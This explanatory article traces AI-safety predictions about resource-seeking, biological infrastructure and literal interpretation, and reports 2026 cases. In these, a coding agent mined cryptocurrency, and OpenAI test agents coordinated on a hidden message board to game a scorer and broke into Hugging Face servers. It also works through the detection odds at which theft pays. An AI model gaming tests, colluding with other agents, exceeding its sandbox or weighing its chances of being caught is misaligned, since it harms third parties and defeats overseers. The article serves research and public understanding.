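# Three Failure Patterns Predicted for Advanced AI: Hacking for Resources, Building Through Biology, and Taking Commands Literally

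## What are the three failure patterns, and where do they come from?

Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems can cause serious unintended harm and how to prevent it, have long made three predictions about capable systems. Such a system might break into computers to gain computing power, use biology to build its own physical infrastructure, or follow the wording of a command in a way that defeats the command's purpose. Most of these writers had in mind a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical machine much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and they wrote before any real system could do such things.

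### The three patterns

*Hacking for resources* means that an AI system breaks into computers, or gets past limits on its access, to gain something beyond what people provided for its task. This is usually computing power, but it can be money, access rights, materials or energy. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a simple example in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers. A superintelligence has one year to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Its own hardware can calculate a trillion digits in that time. TaihuLight, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, would be two hundred times faster. If the superintelligence spends a month taking control of TaihuLight and succeeds, it still ends the year with more than 180 trillion digits. With these numbers, the attempt is worthwhile even if the chance of success is one in two thousand, as long as the machine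 loses no more than the month if it fails.

*Building through biology* means that an AI system uses living cells, or molecules from them, to make physical infrastructure it controls, so that it no longer depends on the factories and power stations people run. A hypothetical example is an alga redesigned to multiply on sunlight and deposit material for the system's machines. Because organisms already copy themselves, this approach looks quicker than building a factory.

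*Taking commands literally* means that a system satisfies the words of a command, or the measure that stands for it, in a way that goes against the command's evident purpose. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) gives the example of the golem, a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it. When told to polish a dish, the golem keeps polishing until the dish is as thin as paper.

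### Some terms

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or browsing the web. An example is a program that compares trains, books a seat and moves your dentist's appointment. A program that only tells you when the trains leave is not much of an agent.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates the difference with air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but they bought it because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, a system can pursue computing power without being built to want it. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that very different final goals make the same instrumental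 goals useful, and *resource acquisition* is the standard example.

*Reinforcement learning* is training in which actions that lead to a higher score become more likely. *Reward hacking* is when an AI system earns the score in a way that defeats the purpose the score was meant to measure. Similarly, a dog that gets a biscuit for every shoe it brings in from the garden may start carrying shoes out to bring back in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known case from about a decade earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

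Developers often run agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that is supposed to have no contact with other systems. For example, a model can edit a slide deck there without affecting anything outside.

The last pair of terms matters most for interpreting evidence. *Capability* is what a system can do when asked, and *propensity* is what it tends to do unasked. Any locksmith can open your front door, but very few would do it uninvited. A test in which researchers instruct a model to break into a computer measures its capability but gives little information about its propensity.

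### From genies to an FAQ

People have long feared servants who take commands literally. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points to genies and King Midas, and traces the application to AI back at least to the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. In 1984 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky raised the same concern in an afterword to a Vernor Vinge novel, and Muehlhauser and Helm quote the afterword at length. Minsky wrote that when we let a servant choose the means, we may learn too late that it has misread our goals, and that the more methods it can use, the more we risk accidents. He added that stating our goals more clearly would not be enough, because the goals themselves are ambiguous.

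Resource acquisition also has a founding story. An AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was then unproven, turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity along the way. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature first appeared, refers readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) for the details and suggests that the idea may go back to Minsky.

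The predictions appear together in the *Singularity FAQ*, which Muehlhauser wrote for the Singularity Institute (which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and announced on LessWrong. A revised version, current to 2013, survives as MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. It says that great intelligence would produce great power because a superintelligence could hack into vulnerable networks and commandeer them for computing power. It could also take over machines connected to those networks, use them to build more machines, invent nanotechnology and manipulate people, all much faster than humans could respond. This passage contains almost all of the hacking pattern. It also contains almost all of the infrastructure pattern, but with machines and nanotechnology in place of the living cells in the biological version.

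All of that concerns capability. Several questions later, the FAQ makes a claim about propensity: whatever its goals, a superintelligence would tend to commandeer useful resources, "including the energy and elements on which human life depends". This claim rests on the argument from instrumental convergence, for which the FAQ cites a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

MIRI argues that most simple proposals for making a superintelligence safe would fail because of two traits. *Superpower* is the ability to reshape the world in highly efficient ways that defy human expectations. *Literalness* is the tendency to act on the mechanisms the designers built rather than on what they hoped those mechanisms would do. A common example is a machine with the goal of maximising human happiness. Rewiring people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars might be easier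 for it than maintaining a world that suits them as they are.

This definition of literalness combines two claims. The first is that a machine acts according to its mechanisms, which is close to a truism and is equally true of a machine that has learned from examples what people usually mean. The FAQ also claims that a superintelligence "will act only on precise specifications of rules and values". This is a prediction about how such a machine would work, and it could turn out false.

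The first readers of the *Singularity FAQ* objected to some of its details. One questioned the claim that an AI designed to minimise human suffering "would" kill all humans, and Muehlhauser changed the word to "might". Another questioned his claim that an AI forbidden to harm people, with harm defined as thwarting human desires, could rewire those desires. People also desire to keep the desires they have, the reader replied, so the rewiring would itself break the rule. A third participant answered that this depends on whose desires count. If the machine scores each possible future by the desires of the people living in that future, it can raise the score by rewiring them. If it uses the desires people had on the day it was switched on, rewiring gains nothing, but those desires then govern the rest of history. "Literal" obedience is therefore less definite than it sounds, since one English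 sentence can become several different goals when written as a formula.

Superpower and literalness also appear in a 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm, whose abstract was published in November 2011 under an earlier title, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*. In the chapter, the two traits belong to a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that announces it will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running one pleasant experience in a loop. Muehlhauser and Helm then argue that a sufficiently powerful machine would resemble the genie.

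Both traits probably appeared first in the FAQ. A footnote in the chapter credits them to section 4.1 of a 2011 text by Muehlhauser, and the FAQ defines them in its section 4.1. The chapter's bibliography lists a different Muehlhauser essay for that year, but this looks like a mistake.

### Bostrom's names and Alexander's retelling

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field its more technical vocabulary. In *perverse instantiation*, as Grace explains it, the AI carries out the request, but the best way to do so is destructive and nobody foresaw it. The philosopher John Danaher discusses Bostrom's main example in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, and it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. When they rule out direct interference with the muscles, the AI stimulates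 the part of the brain that controls them, because the fix blocked one method without changing the goal.

*Infrastructure profusion* occurs when an AI turns more and more matter into means of achieving its goal, at humanity's expense. In Grace's summary, Bostrom argues that a modest goal would not necessarily prevent this. An agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips can never be quite certain that there are ten. More checking always makes success slightly more probable, and the agent cares about nothing else, so it always prefers checking to stopping. It might go on to build an enormous computer just to look for ways it could have miscounted.

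"Perverse instantiation" and "infrastructure profusion" are narrower than the everyday patterns in one respect. Bostrom classes both as *malignant* failure modes, which the EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as those that end in an existential catastrophe. The boat that never finishes its race follows its score literally, but it is far from a perverse instantiation in this sense. Infrastructure profusion is broader in another respect, because the term doesn't specify a method, and hacking and biology would be two possible ones.

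Alexander's FAQ, which he describes as loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, carried these ideas to people who would never read the original. He imagines a superintelligence that spreads across the world's computers by hacking, then bargains for enough resources to build its own industrial base. His example of taking a command literally is a machine told to cure cancer. If it considers only how little cancer remains, how soon, and with what probability of success, then hacking into a nuclear base and launching every missile does better than any medicine on all three counts.

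These writers were describing a hypothetical kind of machine. Muehlhauser and Helm explicitly excluded the reinforcement learners of their day, which they thought might seize control of their own reward signal and never become superintelligent. They meant a future design with an explicit formula that assigns a value to states of the world. According to Arbital in 2016, machine learning was not yet advanced enough for instrumental convergence to start to show. Ten years later, OpenAI reported that models under test had escaped their sandboxes and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Those models had been trained with reinforcement learning, the method that Muehlhauser and Helm had excluded.

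### One kind of failure or two?

Hacking and building through biology are means a system could use to pursue almost any goal, good or bad. Literal interpretation concerns which goal the system pursues after someone gives it a command. Arbital makes the same distinction more formally by classifying an instrumental strategy as a feature of a policy (a way of choosing actions) and not of a utility function (the formula that ranks outcomes), which makes it a different type of thing from a final goal.

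Each of the two can also occur without the other. The golem ruins the dish without taking anything that doesn't belong to it. A benevolent superintelligence that wanted a flourishing civilisation, and understood perfectly what people mean by that, could still build a slightly larger and happier one with slightly more matter and energy.

Danaher nevertheless calls infrastructure profusion a specific form of perverse instantiation, with some justification. Nobody who orders paperclips wants the planet turned into paperclip factories, so the factories violate the intention behind the order just as the frozen smiles do. One of Bostrom's own cases has features of both patterns. An AI whose goal is to maximise its future reward signal, with later reward counting for less, takes over its own reward circuit and holds the signal at maximum. This satisfies the goal literally, but the AI then has a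 reason to gather every available resource to keep the signal there.

Arbital points out in an aside that if a particular oak tree matters enough to you, you will not cut it down for wood, however useful wood may be. By the same reasoning, a system whose final goal gave proper weight to other people's property and safety would have a reason not to break into their computers, even when it could use the computing power. Harmful resource acquisition would then always result from something missing from the goal, and all three patterns would have the same cause. This conclusion assumes that the system has a stable final goal and chooses its means to serve that goal. It would not apply to a system that had merely picked up break-ins as a habit because they raised its score in training, a possibility that received little attention when the list was drawn up.

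## Why would a system with a harmless goal seek more resources?

More computing power, money or energy makes almost any job easier. The argument that an AI would seek more resources builds on this fact, and its examples are deliberately goals that seem harmless, such as winning at chess or calculating pi.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that a harmless goal does not make a machine harmless. When he presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, his example was a robot that plays chess. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that unless its designers take great care, the robot will resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

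The argument starts from a minimal definition of an intelligent system as one that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. This definition applies whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers.

Next he argues that a system able to modify itself will increasingly behave like the rational agent of economics. Suppose you would rather be in Memphis than in New York, in New York than in Chicago, and in Chicago than in Memphis. You could travel in circles for ever, spending money without ending up better off. A system that inspects its own design has a reason to remove such loops from its preferences before anyone exploits them. An agent without them behaves as if it were maximising *expected utility*, which means giving every outcome a number, weighting the number by the outcome's probability, and picking the action with the highest total.

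All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these helps an agent achieve almost any goal. A chess robot with more processors can look further ahead and win more games. Its goal includes nothing about who owns the processors, so by default it has no reason to avoid harming others to get them. Omohundro also doubted that barriers would keep such a system from resources, because it would treat each barrier as one more problem to solve.

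He called these "drives", which he defined as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The claim is about what happens by default, so a designer who counteracts them doesn't disprove it.

### Bostrom's version

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) thought "drive" was a misleading word. People with all sorts of goals file tax returns because not filing causes trouble, but nobody has a drive to file one. He also based the argument less on self-modification and more on two general theses.

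The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could spend its existence counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, so knowing that a machine is intelligent doesn't tell you its goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* still makes some prediction possible. Bostrom writes that certain things help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, and much of the later dispute is about whether that implication holds.

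A machine with the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis could end up turning the solar system into computer hardware. It has to search through possible proofs, and a second computer would let it search more of them per hour, so it has a reason to take one. The same reasoning applies to a third computer and to the factory that makes computers. No amount of hardware is enough while the answer is still uncertain, and nothing in the goal counts against using materials that belong to people, or the people themselves.

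Even after the machine had a proof, it could go on gathering hardware to check it, for the same reason that the agent with ten paperclips never finishes counting them. Bostrom, whose own version has 32 paperclips, adds that the checking continues only if acquiring more resources has no downside that matters to the agent and no other action has higher expected utility. If the goal included even a small penalty for using electricity, at some point another check would no longer be worth it.

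He also considers the objection that people pile up wealth largely for social reasons, such as status and influence, so a machine with no rivals might be content with a modest amount. He answers that the value of a resource depends on what technology can make of it. A superintelligence with mature technology could turn matter and energy into faster thinking, backup systems or defences. Even if its final goal concerned only one small region of space, it could use resources from elsewhere to protect that region and calculate how best to arrange it.

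The argument is weaker for less powerful agents and strongest for machines that are least like the ones we have now. Bostrom accepts that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for a system that has no easy way to do it, and that powerful competitors complicate the argument in ways he didn't claim to understand.

### A worked example

A system of ordinary ability has to weigh the risk of trying to take more resources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 60% chance of finishing its task, or 80% with twice the computing power. It can try to take that power from someone else's machine. The attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the system caught and stopped, in which case it fails the task. Otherwise, its chance of finishing stays at 60%.

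| Result of the attempt | Probability | Chance of finishing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gets the extra power | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| The attempt fails and nobody notices | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Someone catches the system | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 64% |

Leaving the other machine alone gives a 60% chance of finishing, which is lower than the chance with an attempt, so a system that counts only its chance of finishing will make the attempt. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, unnoticed failures fall to 30% of cases and the chance of finishing with an attempt drops to 58%, so the system does better to leave the other machine alone.

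The system breaks even when its chance of getting caught is one in six. The extra power adds 20 percentage points and the system gets it half the time, for an average gain of 10 points. If the system is caught, it loses all 60 points it would otherwise have had, and 10 divided by 60 is one sixth.

A system with a hard task has less to lose. If the extra power would raise its chance of success from 30% to 50%, the gain is the same 20 points, but the break-even risk rises to one in three. With an easy task, where the extra power raises the chance from 95% to 99%, a risk of just over 2% makes the attempt a bad idea. This reasoning suggests that break-ins would happen mainly when a system is struggling.

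The owner of the hacked machine may lose a week's work, or a hospital may lose its booking system, but the AI's calculation leaves out these losses. It includes the risk of getting caught only because getting caught would end the task.

The loss affects the system's choice only if somebody includes it in the goal, as a penalty for each successful theft. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 and the risk of getting caught is 10%. Without a penalty, attempting the theft is worth 0.04 more than not attempting it. The attempt succeeds half the time, so a penalty above 0.08 makes not attempting it the better choice. The penalty applies whether or not anyone notices the theft. If nobody could catch the system, an attempt would give it a 70% chance of finishing the task, and only a penalty above 0.20 would deter it.

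The example leaves out the obvious alternative of asking the owner. Arbital warns that a strategy that is better than nothing isn't necessarily the best one. A $20,000 ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you would do better to buy one elsewhere for $400. If the owner agrees to one request in four and asking has no downside, asking yields 65%, slightly more than stealing. But the system can also ask first and steal if the owner refuses, which yields 68% if asking doesn't put the owner on guard.

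### What happens to a region the agent ignores?

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It responds to people who thought a superintelligence would leave us alone. The physicist Frank Tipler, for instance, had argued that resources are so abundant that a powerful agent would not need ours.

Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the resources it holds determine which actions it can choose. Its utility is a sum with one term for the final state of each region:

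U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Suppose people live in region *h*, and the agent is indifferent to *h*, meaning that its term for *h* has the same value whatever happens there. Will the agent leave *h* alone?

Every optimal strategy takes resources from *h* if two conditions hold. First, the agent must have what the paper calls a *cheap lunch* in *h*, a course of action that may require resources at the start but eventually returns them all, as solar panels return the energy used to make them. Second, the resources taken from *h* must let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without them. Richer supplies elsewhere don't change this, because the agent can take both.

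A further theorem covers an agent that is not entirely indifferent to what happens in *h*. Let Δ be the largest difference that events in *h* can make to its utility. If the agent can gain more than Δ elsewhere by using resources from *h*, every optimal strategy still takes resources from *h*, so a little concern for the people there does not protect them. The penalty in the worked example corresponds to Δ.

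An agent that cares about a region can still harm its residents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, or use one unit to flip a cell. Its utility is the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more heavily than others. If the residents of a region *h* like its particular mixture of 0s and 1s, they lose it whether or not *h* has weight. If *h* has no weight and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, the agent burns every cell in *h*, or all but one. If *h* does have weight, the agent fills it with 1s and burns any cells whose energy it can use better elsewhere.

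Others had replied to Omohundro that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. In the model, this holds only as long as trade brings in more than force, which is the same problem as with the system that asks first.

The proofs are short, and the paper acknowledges that the theorems will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems assume an agent that always finds the best strategy, which in practice would require something close to omniscience. The model also treats the agent as separate from the universe it acts on, which makes its computing power and survival awkward to represent. Each action has one certain result, so the model can't include a 10% chance of getting caught, which might determine whether a real system tries to gain more resources.

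### How many goals favour keeping options open?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked instead for what share of possible goals it is best to seek power. They used the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and its action determines how likely each next state is. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy is one that no other policy beats.

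They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect starting from *s*. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

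Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent will soon settle in one state for good. At a dead end, it gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If it can choose between two states, it takes the better one, for an average of 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4.

The main proof is a counting argument, which a fork in the road can illustrate. Turning left leads to state A, and turning right leads to a choice between B and C. Three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the states in six ways. Left is best in the two cases where A gets the 3, and right is best in the other four. Other numbers give the same result, because swapping the rewards of A and B turns any case that favours left into one that favours right. The paper's claim that "most" reward functions favour an action refers to a count of this kind over the rearrangements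 of a reward function.

Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so under most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but an arbitrary reward function replaces the score, it is usually still best not to die straight away, because there are so many other places to end up.

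The tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the environment, and the model contains no instincts. This answers the complaint that people who worry about power-seeking are projecting human instincts onto machines.

But the theorems are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also give an example in which one route has more power than the other (3/4 against 2/3), but the route with less power is best for two thirds of randomly chosen reward functions. The results cover only optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have, in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. They state that their paper doesn't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

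Turner has since become a severe critic of this work. In a later paper, he and Prasad Tadepalli removed one of its limitations by showing that the agent need not be optimal. The argument depends on being able to use the same decision procedure for different goals, which is also possible with a procedure that settles for a good enough result.

Turner's more serious objection is that the original paper leads people to treat the reward function as the system's goal. In today's training methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The trained network need not have reward as its goal.

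Counting possible goals also doesn't tell you which ones training will produce. Turner cites a network that learned from 992 examples to add four-digit numbers, including sums it hadn't seen. Almost every mathematical function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to other sums, so someone counting such functions would expect the network to fail on new ones. Turner now thinks that thousands of hours of work on the power-seeking theorems were misdirected.

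### Which goals should we count?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis by imagining an agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that instrumental rationality does bias Sia towards leaving less to chance, keeping the desires she has, and having more choices later. But he finds no better than even odds that she will choose what promotes her survival or gets her more resources.

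One reply is that his models contain no action that resembles acquiring resources, so they could hardly show a bias towards it. The bias towards having more choices later also seems to restore much of Bostrom's conclusion, since money and computing power are among the most common ways to have more choices. But that depends on the situation, since a break-in that gets the system switched off leaves it with no choices.

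Much of the disagreement comes from counting different sets of possible goals. If a system could want any conceivable course of events, then for every desire that favours owning more computers, another favours owning fewer. Arbital counts only goals that a short computer program could express and that an agent could feasibly plan for, and it calls a strategy convergent if it looks best for at least 90% of them. This set includes "make as many paperclips as possible" but excludes an intricate preference about the position of every atom. It seems closer to the goals people would give a machine, but developers don't choose goals at random, so no choice of set establishes what a trained system will do.

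Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much. To say that an agent will choose the option with more power, you have to rank its options by power, and often you can't do that without knowing its goal. For example, whether ten million dollars gives an agent more power than an administrator's password at a data centre depends on what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It also seems informative in the simplest hacking case, where the agent chooses between some computing power and twice as much, with everything else equal, but a risk of getting caught would make the options differ in more than computing power.

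Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raise a narrower objection, a "timing problem", to the claim that a rational agent will protect its present goals from change. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. If it gives up a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to it. A natural reply is that the agent decides before its goals change. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and could fall under the influence of an arsonist. By its current standards, a future in which it burns books is terrible, so it has a reason now to prevent that future. The dispute depends on whether rationality demands anything of an agent at the moment it changes its mind.

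This problem affects resource acquisition less. A system working on a task tonight has a reason to take a computer that would help, even if it will have forgotten the task by next year. The objection would matter more for long projects, because a system has less reason to spend years on its own power station if it may lose interest in what the station was for.

### From useful to sought

An agent may be unlikely to pursue something even if it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

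In terms of the worked example, Thorstad's sum includes a large penalty. The bank example shows that the conclusion depends on what else is in the goal, but it doesn't refute Omohundro, who was describing systems in which nobody had counteracted the tendency. We can't use theorems about agents with one simple goal to determine whether a trained system has anything like Thorstad's scruples.

Thorstad then distinguishes ordinary pursuit of power from catastrophic pursuit. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Anyone arguing that AI will cause human extinction has to show that AI systems would pursue power to that last extreme, and he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems do so. Hacking for resources requires a much less extreme pursuit of power, since a system that breaks into one company's servers has gone about as far as a bank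 robber.

His evidence that scruples might come with training is weaker than the logical point. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do 300 steps into a frustrating task, when nobody is asking about ethics and there is a password in a file.

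The argument applies to a trained system in the way Omohundro and Bostrom intended only if the system chooses actions for their consequences. The system also has to know, as Arbital describes it, that it is a program and tends to achieve more when it runs on more resources. It has to notice an opportunity to get more resources and judge it better than the alternatives, including asking. And it has to give other people's property too little weight to change that judgment. Developers can influence each of these conditions, so knowing that resources are useful isn't enough to predict how often trained systems will seek them. That has to be tested by experiment.

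A system could also pick up the habit of grabbing computing power without working out what the power is for. Arbital briefly mentions how this could happen. Programmers give a program more computing power, it does better, and training reinforces the behaviour that went with the improvement. In tests, a system that does the calculation should stop when the risk of getting caught passes one in six, or when more power would no longer help with the task, while a system that has only the habit may continue.

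## Have AI systems broken into computers to gain resources?

AI systems broke into other people's computers many times in 2026, but rarely to gain computing power. They mostly gained access to a system, *credentials* (passwords and digital keys), or information that might help them pass a test. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot steals processors to play better chess. In the closest real case, an agent already had the processors and used them for a different purpose.

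Nearly every known case happened while a developer or institute was training or testing a model, often with the usual safety filters switched off, so they are a poor guide to how products behave in ordinary use. There are still many cases, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) had labelled 20 posts on his blog "accidental-cyberattacks" by 10 October.

### A coding agent that mined cryptocurrency

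ROME is a coding agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside sandboxes. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report mostly about training such agents efficiently, describes what went wrong.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in exchange for digital coins. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

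The agent had diverted graphics processors from its own training to cryptocurrency mining. In one episode, it had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This kind of connection can let an outsider get past a firewall. The prompts contained no instructions to mine or to open the connection, and the tasks didn't require either.

This case involves computing power, but it fits the prediction only loosely. The team had already set those processors aside for the agent's training, so the agent misused them rather than breaking into a computer to get them. It stood to gain money. Under the standard argument, a system would also gather resources because they help with its goal, and digital coins don't help fix a bug in a program. *Let It Flow* calls the events instrumental side effects of the agent's freedom to use tools, but quotes no reasoning in which the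 agent connects the coins to a task. The mining may have been just a habit. The paper also doesn't include how much the agent mined or who would have received it.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The largest case grew out of a test of hacking ability, but the behaviour behind it started earlier, on tasks unrelated to hacking. According to OpenAI, on 8 May 2026 an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet connection, though OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to get online through an internal library of software packages, one of its few tools, but failed.

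Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that some other agent might have a copy and left a note in the package library: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and started adding their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same credentials for the library, so leaving notes didn't require a break-in. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the library that got them onto the internet, partly with information from the notes.

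OpenAI then missed several chances to foresee what would happen. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board, along with some of the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package library. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff who investigated traced the activity to a hacking test and identified the improvised message board, but decided the test didn't need to stop.

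On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the library. While restoring it, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control. The responders rebuilt the library, blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and let testing resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI later acknowledged that the leaders who handled this response did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although one of its teams had seen it in May.

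### 1,200 agents on a message board

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve secret data, which serves as proof of success. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be especially persistent. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do.

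OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that the instructions gave each agent one program to hack inside the test and clearly limited the agent to the specified flaw, with a warning that any other route would count as a failure.

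OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a new message board in the package library to ask for help with an impossible task. About 1,200 agents had joined by 13 July, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Models like these write out their reasoning as they work, and when one agent found the board, its reasoning began, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents gave one another assignments and agreed on words for "hold" and "stop". Some recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but produce information for the group. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

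Most of this work was meant to fool the program that scored the test. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret data for any of their tasks, so they already had something to submit. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the data and passed without trying to get around one.

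The agents turned to Hugging Face because records of other ExploitGym runs might be stored there. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think clues about the scorer mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their task had no solution.

### What the agents gained

On 10 July an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal confidential data. After a second agent reproduced this, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack, and about 700 agents took part in total. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

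The agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers that handle the platform's live datasets and gained full control of at least one machine. They had also taken credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code, but none of this gave them what they were looking for. Activity dropped sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

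Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring alert went off about agents inside OpenAI's network, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

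The agents did acquire some computing power. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computers over the internet, had left a machine open to anyone who found it. Agents took it over and ran much of the attack from there. They used it for its internet connection and don't seem to have needed its processing speed. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model also gained administrator control over a group of machines in OpenAI's own cloud. The older writers worried about this kind of control, but the agents used it to change network settings, which may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

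For the independent account, Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found cases where the model favored the agents it was reading about, and they warn that some of the anecdotes may be too charitable. The count of more than 70,000 messages and files comes from a copy of the message board, but the figures for how many agents joined the board and the attack also depend on the transcripts, and so partly on the AI agents' reading of them.

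### Three Claude models and three real targets

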